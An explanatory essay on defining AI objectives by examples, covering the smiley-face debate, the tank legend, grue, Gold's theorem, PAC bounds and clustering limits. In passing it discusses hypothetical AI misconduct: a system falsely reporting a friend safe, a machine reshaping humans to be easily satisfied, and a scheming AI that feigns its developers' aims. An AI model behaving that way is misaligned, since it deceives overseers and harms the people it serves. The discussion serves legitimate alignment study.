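# Specifying a target concept for AI systems from sampled examples: ambiguity and sampling bias

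## What does it mean to define an AI's objective by examples?

An AI system's objective is whatever its training or planning pushes it to bring about. Developers sometimes write the objective down as a rule or a formula, such as the score in a video game. Often they instead show the system examples and leave it to infer the category they share. Spam filters, face recognisers and chatbots all learn at least part of their behaviour this way. Since about 2000, writers on AI safety have debated whether this method could give a very capable system the goals its developers intend.

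Suppose a farmer wants a phone app to find photographs that show a cow. The target concept is the category the farmer has in mind, including how the farmer would want the app to sort pictures that nobody has taken yet. The concept's extension is everything that falls under it, in this case every possible photograph of a cow. The farmer cannot provide the whole extension, only a sample, which consists of two hundred pictures, half of them with cows, and the way the farmer got them, by walking round the farm in summer. The app learns from most of these pictures, which form the training set. The farmer keeps the rest for a held-out test, to check whether what the app learned carries over to new pictures.

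A hypothesis is one candidate rule for sorting all possible pictures, such as "shows a cow" or "shows a large animal on grass". If every cow in the sample stands in a meadow and no horse does, both rules sort the training set correctly. Both also pass the held-out test, because the held-out pictures come from the same walks. The sample then underdetermines the concept, meaning that several hypotheses fit it but disagree about other cases. A cow on a beach is a distinguishing case, since the two rules give different answers there. Grass is a spurious feature, one that goes with cows in the sample but is not part of being a cow. The app's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one fitting rule over another. Every learner that goes beyond memorising needs such a bias, because the examples alone don't determine the rule.

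The cow on the beach is a real example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a paper on image recognition in unfamiliar settings. The paper shows a recogniser's output for several photographs of cows. The recogniser labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for a cow on a beach its top labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", and not "cow".

### Four ways to specify by instances

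The most familiar way to define an objective by examples is to use labelled cases. A person marks each instance as inside or outside the category, as the farmer does, and the system looks for a rule that reproduces the marks. Another way is to use unlabelled clusters. A program sorts instances into groups by some measure of similarity, and the designers then choose the group they want. They assume that the measure puts the boundary where they would have put it.

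A demonstration conveys the category through behaviour. Someone drives the car or folds the shirt, and the system infers what that person was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, is a mathematical version of this. An agent tries to identify another agent's reward function, the quantity that the other agent acts to increase, and then maximises it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) points to a gap in the existing versions: what people prefer to observe is not always what they want. In one example, an operator's friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the money saved on improving the operator's life. If it reports in both cases that the friend is safe, a trusting operator may well prefer what they see in the second case, though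 hardly anyone who knew the facts would.

In a comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model to give preferred outputs higher scores, then use those scores to train another model. The category here, such as "a good answer", comes in degrees, and the person never has to give any single answer a numerical score.

A learned category becomes an objective once a system uses it to choose what to do. In one design Soares sketches, the system builds a causal model of its surroundings, predicts the outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes, and takes the action with the highest-rated one. The labelled examples adjust the ratings. Providing examples is harder here than in photo-sorting, because the things to be sorted are possible states of the world, and it is not obvious what format a data set of those would have.

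Developers accept such difficulties because they have no better method for many categories. According to Soares, writing a formal criterion for a cat in a video stream is difficult if not impossible, yet people can train a recogniser that finds cats. He suggests that human values might call for the same approach. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had reached a similar view starting from the three laws that Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws are always ambiguous and need judgement to apply, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer hunting for loopholes in the laws meant to restrain it.

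### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

In a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard proposed giving machines values in place of laws. Developers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as innate emotional values, so that human happiness reinforces a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. Hibbard warned that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to bring about the deaths of unhappy people, and he took as his model a mother's love, which values each child.

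Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan was fatal. In an early form of his objection, posted to the SL4 mailing list in May 2003, he argued that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a goal defined by happy expressions. The system would seem to work until it had the power to make them. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that this described a reflex, not an intelligence. He wrote that a baby loves its mother at first for warmth, milk and smiles, and that as its mind develops, those simple values become attached to a rich model of who she is. He argued that an intelligent machine would likewise come to connect happiness with family life, freedom, food and friends. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice mattered to him, but had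 never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted the 2001 column. He asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class, and if so, whether a superintelligence with that network for its values would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. His public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

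Yudkowsky distinguished telling things apart from classifying them. Any computer can tell two photographs apart by checking whether their pixels are equal, he wrote on 12 June, but the pixels don't show which photograph counts as a positive example. In his example, the training data labels three smiles as positive and some dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative. The system later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and smiley faces. One rule that fits the training data accepts only human smiles, and another also accepts smiley faces. *Magical Categories*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, adds that the rule the system picks depends on how it performs induction, whereas the correct rule depends on the preferences of the person who labeled the data. More computing power does not make the two rules match, because there are vastly more ways to sort possible pictures than there are possible pictures.

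Hibbard replied three days later that people constantly depend on shared classifications, and agree on them well enough to know what they mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with humans will classify within the human consensus, and that there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley is not a human being. By then he had dropped the hard-wired recogniser. In his 2004 design, one set of processes kept learning to recognise humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and another set learned how to act.

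This position is stronger than the one Yudkowsky first attacked, and it narrows the disagreement to two points. The first is whether relying on human agreement avoids the problem. Yudkowsky thought it did not, because the system must also learn from examples what counts as a human agreeing. It could count a tiny loudspeaker chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement, just as it could count a smiley as a smile. The second point concerns cases on which no consensus exists yet. Yudkowsky argued that pictures of the living and the dead from ancient Greece hold no information about whether switching off a modern patient's life support is murder, because nobody who sorted such pictures would have had to think about life support. Hibbard accepted that people disagree about some cases and claimed only that the system would match human judgments where people agree. That is a fair reply about the smiley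 faces, provided that someone asks people about them in time.

Hibbard later retracted the proposal, though not for Yudkowsky's reason. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) concedes that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard still rejected the claim about smiling faces and called it moot. Soares therefore misreports him slightly by presenting the 2012 note as an admission that the machine would mass-produce cheap animatronic figures with happy expressions.

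### The tank story and a case that did happen

Yudkowsky supported his objection with a parable that had circulated in AI for years. As he tells it in *Magical Categories*, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried its own photographs, and the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Testing on the other half of the researchers' photographs could not reveal this because they had the same pattern.

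Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be fact, and it almost certainly isn't. Its tellings conflict even when they cite the same source. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a legend and said the tanks were photographed in sunshine. Soares cites that article but says the tanks were photographed under cloud. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) also cites it, but describes a network meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, with the Soviet tanks in the sun. Marvin Minsky attributed the problem to how the film was developed. In *Detecting Tanks*, an attempt to find the story's source, Jeff Kaufman notes that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book published the same year as the article, but left out the word "legend".

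The most thorough investigation is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects versions of the story from several decades and finds no original incident behind any of them. The most likely source is a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 having asked about half a century earlier, after a talk in Los Angeles on training a network to detect tanks. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. A real project at the company Philco-Ford did look for tanks in aerial photographs in 1962–63, and one of its researchers, Laveen Kanal, remembered it working well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team also processed its images in a way that removed overall brightness, which would have made the mistake in the legend hard to make. It is a reasonable guess,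 but still a guess, that Fredkin was commenting on this project.

The same investigation recommends replacing the story with real cases, since a myth is no evidence of how common or serious the fault is. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described one from his own laboratory. Taylor and colleagues report, from a conversation with him, that his group made microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and a classifier identified the bugs with remarkable accuracy from the size of the bubbles in the slides. Dietterich's own written account, quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, gives different details. The project covered 54 classes of insects, stored in boxes by class, and student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one box at a time. The bubbles that formed in the alcohol varied from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well until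 the group made a saliency map, an image that marks which parts of a photograph affect the output, and saw that the classifier was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich's own account deserves more trust on the details, but both accounts agree that the group worked on different classes on different days, so the bubbles differed by class. Dietterich advised randomising the order of such work even when one does not know what one is guarding against.

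### Representation, selection and action

Hibbard and Yudkowsky talked past each other partly because they were answering different questions. Hibbard's claim that a system would "certainly not be fooled" concerns whether it can represent the intended concept, in this case by distinguishing a human smile from a picture of one. He turned out to be right about this. Current AI models easily distinguish the two and, if asked, can correctly identify which one Hibbard meant.

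Whether the sample picks out that concept is a separate question, which Yudkowsky illustrated by supposing that the researchers in the parable had wanted a weather detector. With the same photographs and labels, a slightly different algorithm might have given them a tank detector instead. Both networks would be able to detect tanks and clouds. The photographs don't determine whether the researchers wanted to detect tanks or weather, so the learner's inductive bias, further examples, or knowledge about people that the system has from elsewhere must settle it. Hibbard's appeal to human consensus is best read as a proposal for supplying that knowledge.

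A system might also represent the concept, work out from the sample that its designers meant this one, and still not act on it. Soares compares this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction and do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Understanding the purpose of a process does not oblige anyone to adopt it, so he infers that designers must deliberately build a system to pursue their intentions as well as understand them. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, finds this picture incoherent. He argues that a superintelligence would know that its own reasoning is fallible and would treat its programmers' protests as evidence of a design error; only a machine with a built-in belief in its own infallibility would reply "I don't care." His argument has more force against a machine that holds its conclusions rigidly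 than against one that accepts every fact its programmers offer, including that they meant something else, but whose ratings of outcomes do not depend on what they meant.

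## Can a finite set of examples single out one category?

In a small version of the tank story, we can count every concept a learner could adopt. Suppose photographs differ in only three ways: whether they show a tank, whether the sky is cloudy, and whether it is morning. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of photograph. A concept accepts or rejects each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Few of them have a name in English. For example, one accepts only photographs of tanks on cloudy mornings and of empty forest on sunny afternoons.

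The researchers photograph tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine, in the morning and the afternoon alike. Their labels settle four of the eight kinds. Each of the other four could still go either way, so 2⁴ = 16 concepts fit the sample. Four of these ignore the time of day:

| Kind of photograph | In the sample? | "tank" | "cloudy" | "tank and cloudy" | "tank or cloudy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
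| Tank, cloudy | yes | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Empty forest, sunny | yes | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Tank, sunny | no | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Empty forest, cloudy | no | reject | accept | reject | accept |

The remaining twelve also depend on the time of day. One of them amounts to "tank" in the morning and "cloudy" in the afternoon.

The sample has eliminated 240 concepts. Held-out photographs from the same source cannot eliminate any more, because they show the same four kinds and the sixteen remaining concepts all agree about those kinds. The training photographs have already eliminated any concept that disagreed. One photograph of a tank on a sunny morning would eliminate eight of the sixteen, and one photograph of each missing kind would leave a single concept.

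Taking a vote among the sixteen concepts that fit the examples does not help either. Eight accept the tank on a sunny morning and eight reject it, and the vote splits the same way for every other kind of case missing from the examples. A learner with no preference among these concepts can only guess at random in such cases.

Labeling all the missing cases is easy when there are only eight kinds, but infeasible with real images. Yudkowsky calculates that there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images measuring 256 by 256 pixels, and the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. Without an inductive bias, a learner would need a label for every image.

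### Grue and the ugly duckling

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that nothing in the logical form of a concept marks it as contrived. This makes it hard to resolve the ambiguity by throwing out contrived concepts, such as "tank in the morning, cloudy in the afternoon", and keeping the straightforward ones. For example, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man there is one, even though the two inferences have the same form.

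Goodman's best-known example concerns emeralds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for any emerald first examined after *t*.

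Whether a concept looks contrived depends on the starting vocabulary. "Grue" looks contrived when it is defined using "green" and "blue", because the definition mentions a time. Goodman answered this objection by introducing "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* that are blue and to all other things that are green. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a time, because green things are grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise.

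This proves that evidence and logical form together do not pick out "green", but not that "grue" is just as good a guess, and Goodman did not think it was. He explained the preference for "green" by entrenchment. People have often extended "green" from old cases to new ones and have hardly ever done this with "grue", so "green" is preferred when the evidence supports both equally. Because that record is a fact about people rather than emeralds, a learner without access to it would have no reason to share the preference, whereas one trained on a great deal of human writing could pick up the preference from that writing.

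A learner could group a sunny tank with the labelled photographs it most resembles, but it would need more than a count of shared properties to judge resemblance. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" shows why. If each of the 256 concepts counts as a property, any two of the eight kinds of photograph share exactly 2⁶ = 64, because a concept that includes both can include or exclude each of the other six. A cloudy tank in the morning shares as many concepts with a sunny tank in the morning as with a sunny empty forest in the afternoon, which differs from it in all three attributes. In general, with *n* kinds of thing, any two kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ possible properties. The name comes from Hans Christian Andersen's tale, since on this count an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a more general theorem that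 covers both his duckling and Goodman's emerald.

Nobody believes that everything is equally similar, so some premise must be false. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers the reply that most of the 256 "properties" are not real ones, but finds that the obvious ways of shortening the list don't help. Dropping only the properties that nothing has leaves the counts unchanged. Keeping only the most specific descriptions, one for each kind, leaves no two kinds with a property in common, so all kinds are equally dissimilar. He concludes that some properties must count for more than others, in proportion to how natural or important they are. Those weights are part of a learner's inductive bias. The theorem shows that a learner cannot measure overall similarity without them, but it gives no reason to think that all sets of weights are equally good.

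### Learning from positive examples alone

The grue problem and the ugly duckling theorem concern a fixed body of evidence. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner that keeps seeing examples forever must eventually settle on the right category. He was interested in how children learn a language, so in his model the learner sees only members of the category and gets no feedback on its guesses. The members can appear in any order, but each one appears eventually. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always correct.

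Suppose the category is either "the numbers up to *n*", for some *n*, or "all the positive whole numbers". No learner can succeed on every category in this collection. A hostile teacher can show the number 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses "up to 1", then add 2 and wait for "up to 2", then add 3, and so on. If the learner keeps following, the teacher ends up showing every number, so the right answer is "all", and the learner never settles on it. If the learner instead gets stuck on "all" or any other wrong guess, the teacher keeps repeating the numbers shown so far, and the right answer is "up to *n*", where *n* is the largest of them.

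*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) states the general result that a collection of categories is unlearnable in Gold's sense if it contains an endless series of categories, each larger than the one before, together with the category that combines them all. The difficulty comes from the lack of negative examples, because positive examples never contradict a guess that is too broad (*On the Limits of Language Generation*, 2024).

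Johnson also corrects several misreadings that had spread through cognitive science. The theorem is about collections of categories, so it makes no sense to call a single category unlearnable, because a learner that always guesses that category would be right. The complexity of each category makes no difference. An infinite collection in which no two categories share a member is trivially learnable, because one example identifies the category. The theorem covers every learner, including those with strong biases. A bias helps only if it rules out enough categories to break up the series.

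Drawing the examples at random, instead of letting an adversary choose them, does not solve the problem. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, report that for a collection that fails Gold's test, no learner can guarantee that its chance of error shrinks to zero as random examples accumulate. It sometimes helps to let the learner make several guesses at a time and require only that one be right. In one of their examples, the category is either all the integers or all but one of them. No learner can succeed with one guess at a time, but two are enough. One guess is always "all the integers". The other is that the missing integer is the first one, in a fixed order, that has not yet appeared in the examples. If the category may also be missing two integers, two guesses are no longer enough.

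The task is easier if the learner only has to produce new members of the category. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite categories. In the missing-number example, a learner that keeps naming numbers it hasn't yet seen, and never repeats itself, can name the missing number at most once. It therefore makes at most one mistake, and it never has to find out which number is missing. An AI system could likewise keep producing good instances without having learned the category's boundary.

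Developers are usually better placed than Gold's learner, because they can also label negative examples. According to *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, Gold showed that a wider range of collections becomes learnable when the learner sees negative examples or can ask whether a given item belongs. His theorem doesn't apply to the tank case anyway, because there are only 256 concepts. A learner shown only positive photographs could always guess "exactly the kinds I have seen so far", and it would be right once every kind of positive had appeared. But this learner never generalises, and it depends on Gold's assumption that every member eventually appears, which fails when researchers photograph tanks only under cloud.

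### What a statistical guarantee covers

Machine learning has mostly given up asking for exact identification. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined a more modest goal, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out the definition. Some unknown probability distribution *D* determines how often each kind of instance turns up. The learner receives independent random draws from *D*, each with the label that the target concept *f* gives it. The error of a hypothesis *h* is the probability that *h* and *f* disagree about a fresh draw:

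error(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

A learning algorithm meets the standard for a class of concepts if, for every distribution *D* and every target concept in the class, it has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a hypothesis with error at most ε. The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values require more examples.

When the learner has a finite list *H* of hypotheses, a short argument gives the number of examples it needs. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, goes through it. A hypothesis with error above ε classifies one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and *m* examples in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is no more than e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all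 *m* examples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Keeping that below δ requires

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

For the 256 tank concepts, with an error of at most 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives only about 203 photographs. The guarantee is correct, but the researchers' way of taking photographs never produces a sunny tank or a cloudy empty forest. Under that distribution, all sixteen surviving concepts have zero error, so "cloudy" satisfies the guarantee as well as "tank" does. If the Pentagon photographs all eight kinds equally often, "cloudy" misclassifies four of them and is wrong half the time, which is the chance-level performance in the parable.

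The theorem assumes that the examples in training and in use come from the same distribution, so errors after the distribution changes do not contradict it. Servedio compares this situation to that of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Even when the distribution stays the same, the guarantee allows mistakes that a designer may care about. If a kind of case makes up less than 5% of the distribution, the system can get it wrong every time and still keep its overall error within 5%.

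The formula also depends on how many hypotheses the learner considers. In the textbook chapter's example, 30 yes/no attributes allow about 1.07 billion kinds of instance. If the learner considers only rules that join attributes with "and", such as "red and metal and not square", 752 examples are enough. If it considers every possible concept, the formula gives about 14.9 billion examples, many times the number of kinds of instance. The guarantee is therefore useful only for a learner that has already ruled out nearly all possible concepts. The PAC model provides no safe way to do that, because it assumes that the target is among the concepts that remain.

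### How the examples were chosen

So far the learner has used the examples only to eliminate hypotheses, but it can learn more from them if it knows how someone picked them. Murphy (2006) explains this in *Bayesian concept learning* with a number game from Joshua Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis. Someone thinks of a concept that covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 2, 8, 16 and 64 as examples. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit, but most people feel sure that the concept is powers of two. MIT OpenCourseWare slides (2004) describe a version of the game with 20 participants. After seeing these four numbers, people generalised by the rule "powers of 2", but after 16, 23, 19 and 20 they favoured numbers near 20.

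The calculation behind this intuition assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept itself, which Murphy calls strong sampling. If a hypothesis *h* has |*h*| members, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/|*h*|, and the probability of a particular series of *n* draws is

(1/|*h*|)ⁿ.

If examples are drawn at random from the target category, the size principle favours the smaller of two hypotheses that both fit them, and does so more strongly with each example. Between 1 and 100 there are six powers of two, starting from 2, and fifty even numbers. The four examples, all powers of two, therefore have probability (1/6)⁴ if the category is powers of two and (1/50)⁴ if it is even numbers. The ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1 in favour of powers of two.

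The advantage disappears if the person found the numbers in some other way and then labelled them, which Murphy calls weak sampling. Both hypotheses predict the label "yes" for all four, so the ratio is 1 to 1. The coincidence remains, but it reflects only where the numbers came from. In Murphy's example, a learner that gives equal weight to "powers of two", "even numbers" and "all numbers up to 100" puts the probability that 88 belongs at 2/3 and that 87 belongs at 1/3. Seeing more powers of two collected this way does not change those figures.

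Strong sampling therefore partly answers Gold's difficulty. For categories of finite size, positive examples make an overly broad guess steadily less probable, though they never refute it.

The size principle has to be combined with a prior, the probability a Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any examples. On size alone, "powers of two except 32" beats "powers of two" by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1, because it has only five members. The learner rejects it because its prior is lower. Priors also bring in background knowledge. In Murphy's example, the series is 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If these numbers come from an arithmetical rule, 400 seems a likely member and 1183 an unlikely one. If they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 seems likely and 400 unlikely.

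A false belief about the sampling can also mislead a learner. Suppose a learner sees 50 positive photographs from the tank researchers, all of them cloudy, and assumes they were drawn at random from the target concept, with each kind of photograph in it equally likely. "Tank and cloudy" covers two kinds of photograph, while "tank" and "cloudy" cover four each. On the positive photographs alone, the size principle favours "tank and cloudy" over "tank" by 2⁵⁰ to 1, about a million billion to one. The learner becomes almost certain of the wrong answer because it treats the photographers' schedule as evidence of what they meant. The size principle also can't separate "tank" from "cloudy", because they are the same size.

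### Considerations that never came up

Someone could have taken the photographs missing from the tank case, but Yudkowsky's argument about life support concerns missing examples that nobody could have supplied. If a consideration is the same in every case a person sorts, we can't learn from the labels how the person would have responded to a change in it.

Suppose the tank example has a fourth attribute, which is "no" in every photograph that anyone can take at the time. There are now 16 kinds of photograph and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts. Even if the researchers label all eight kinds they can photograph, 2⁸ = 256 concepts still fit, one for each way of sorting the eight kinds that nobody has seen. Taking more photographs does not help, even with random sampling. Pictures of the living and the dead from ancient Greece would have the same problem, because none of them would show a person who depends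 on modern life support.

The designers could have ruled out molecular smiley faces if anyone had asked, but other cases are harder to settle. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to stop feeding her through a tube. People who agreed about every ordinary death disagreed bitterly about her. He argues that people have to work out the answer in such cases by moral argument, so there may be no settled answer for a learner to find until they do. He thinks people overlook this because their own judgement of a borderline case feels immediate. They see at once that a mannequin isn't a smiling person, and don't notice how much they had to know and care about to see it.

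The argument is sound, but it applies to a particular body of evidence. Pictures sorted into living and dead contain almost no information about why death matters to people. Records of what people have said about sleep, coma, pain and recovery contain a good deal. A learner could use those records to predict what people would say about a case that none of them had seen, but the records don't contain an agreed answer on how to classify Terri Schiavo.

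### What the number of hypotheses proves

Yudkowsky's other argument, from the vast number of possible concepts, has met stronger opposition. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attacks an argument of this kind about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The argument, discussed by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that many more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than not. The essay responds that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always memorise and never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on everything else than fit it and generalise. In fact, neural networks generalise well. The essay attributes the mistake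 to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility.

Some defenders of counting answer that the parody counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. If simple behaviours correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, counting settings would lead us to expect networks to generalise. Others say that it would have been reasonable to expect memorisation before anyone had trained a network, and that experience then showed otherwise. On either defence, the outcome depends on how real learners work, which we can't determine by counting concepts alone.

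The count of sixteen in the tank example does not show that a network has only a one-in-sixteen chance of learning "tank", because training does not make all sixteen possibilities equally likely. Yudkowsky himself concluded that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". His critics could accept that, but they disagree with him about how closely the biases of real learners match what people want.

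However, the critics' best evidence, that networks generalise well instead of memorising, gives little reason to expect a network to learn "tank" rather than "cloudy". Good generalisation rules out hypotheses that fail on held-out data, but both of these succeed on it. Only experiments on trained networks can show which one they tend to learn.

Another reply is that many concepts follow real divisions in the world. Tanks have tracks, armour and a gun, and these features occur together for a reason, so a learner that has picked up a few of them can predict the rest. Blumson recommends this kind of weighting by naturalness, which explains why a child needs only a few examples to learn "dog". It gives little weight to contrived concepts such as "grue" and "tank in the morning, cloudy in the afternoon". But cloudy weather is a real division too. Preferring natural categories could cut the sixteen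 concepts down to a handful, but that handful would still include both "tank" and "cloudy".

Life support also poses a problem for the reply, because a division can be real for centuries and then split in two. In ancient Greece, a person who permanently lost the ability to wake, speak or swallow soon stopped breathing too. Because the signs of death came close together, "alive" and "dead" were a very natural pair of categories. A feeding tube can now keep a person breathing for years after the other abilities have gone. A learner that had found the natural division in the Greek pictures would now have two to choose from, one based on breathing and the other on the capacity for conscious life, and the pictures would fit both.

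## Does grouping similar cases find the category that was meant?

A clustering program groups unlabelled cases, and the groups depend on how it measures similarity. The ugly duckling theorem implies that any useful measure has to give some properties more weight than others, and those weights can determine which category the program finds.

### k-means and the choice of units

The best-known clustering method, k-means, treats each case as a list of numbers, and so as a point in space. The user chooses how many groups there should be, and that number is *k*. The method then looks for the division into *k* groups with the lowest cost, which is

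the sum, over all points, of (distance from the point to the mean of its group)².

In practice a program starts with *k* guessed centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose we describe each of four photographs from the tank story with two numbers, the height in metres of the largest vehicle in view and the cloud cover on a scale from 0 to 3. Empty forest is (0, 0) in sunshine and (0, 3) under cloud. A two-metre tank is (2, 0) in sunshine and (2, 3) under cloud.

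With two groups, dividing the photographs by weather puts the centres at (1, 0) and (1, 3). Every photograph is then at distance 1 from its centre, so the sum of squared distances is 4 × 1² = 4. Dividing them by tank puts the centres at (0, 1.5) and (2, 1.5). Every photograph is then at distance 1.5 from its centre, so the sum is 4 × 1.5² = 9. The grouping with the smallest sum therefore separates sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

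Now suppose the same person records height in half-metres. The first coordinate doubles, and the tank photographs move to (4, 0) and (4, 3). Dividing by weather now gives a total squared distance to the group means of 4 × 2² = 16, while dividing by tank still gives 9. The best grouping therefore separates tanks from empty forest, although the photographs have not changed.

| Grouping | Cost with height in metres | Cost with height in half-metres |
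|---|---|---|
| Sunny / cloudy | 4 | 16 |
| Empty forest / tank | 9 | 9 |
| One photograph / the other three | 8.7 | 16.7 |
| Opposite corners together | 13 | 25 |

A common fix is to rescale the coordinates so that they all have the same spread. The result then no longer depends on the units, but in this example the four points become the corners of a square, and the weather and tank groupings tie for best. The result can also depend on the starting guess. With heights in metres, a program that starts with centres at (0, 1.5) and (2, 1.5) stops at once with the tank grouping, because every point is already nearer to its own centre.

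Unlike the sample in the story, these four photographs include a sunny tank and a cloudy empty forest, so labels would be enough to tell "tank" from "cloudy". Without labels, even a complete set of cases rules out neither grouping.

### Kleinberg's theorem

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, co-author of the later result on language generation, proved a limit on how far a cleverer method can avoid such arbitrary choices. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* considers any method that takes the distances between points and divides the points into groups. Kleinberg names three properties that such a method might be expected to have.

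Scale-invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged, so miles and kilometres give the same result. Richness means that the method can produce every possible division of the points, given some set of distances. Consistency means that if we shrink the distances within the groups the method returned and stretch the distances between those groups, it returns the same groups. The theorem states that no method has all three properties for two or more points.

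The proof shows that a method with all three properties would have to return two different divisions for the same distances. A rich method must be able to return a coarse division, such as animals and tanks, and a finer one, such as cows, horses and tanks. Consistency implies that the method must return a given division whenever the distances within its groups are small enough and the distances between them are large enough. Suppose the cows are extremely close to each other, as are the horses, while the two herds are moderately close together and the tanks are far away. With suitable distances, the method must return "animals and tanks". Now suppose every distance is multiplied by a large number. If the animals within each herd started close enough together, they are still close, but the herds are now far apart, so the method must return "cows, horses and tanks". But scale-invariance requires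 it to return "animals and tanks" again.

A method can satisfy any two of the three properties. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, which starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates only richness, and stopping at a fixed distance violates only scale-invariance. Stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only consistency, because moving one group further away raises the limit and can cause other groups to merge. k-means fails richness, since the user fixes the number of groups, and Kleinberg proves that with enough points it also fails consistency. If a large group tightens into two separate halves, k-means may minimise the total squared distance from points to centres by putting a centre in each half and leaving none for a small group nearby.

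The theorem is less damaging than its title suggests, because consistency is a questionable requirement. When a group tightens into two obvious halves, a good method arguably ought to report them. Kleinberg found that if consistency is relaxed to allow such splits, a scale-invariant method can satisfy it and still return any division except the one that leaves each point on its own. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) avoid the conflict by letting a method return groups inside groups, so that "animals" can contain "cows" and "horses". They prove that uncountably many methods then satisfy versions of all three properties. Any finite number of these methods agree about groups that are far enough apart, but they can disagree about the rest. A designer would still have to choose a method and say which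 level of the nested groups was intended.

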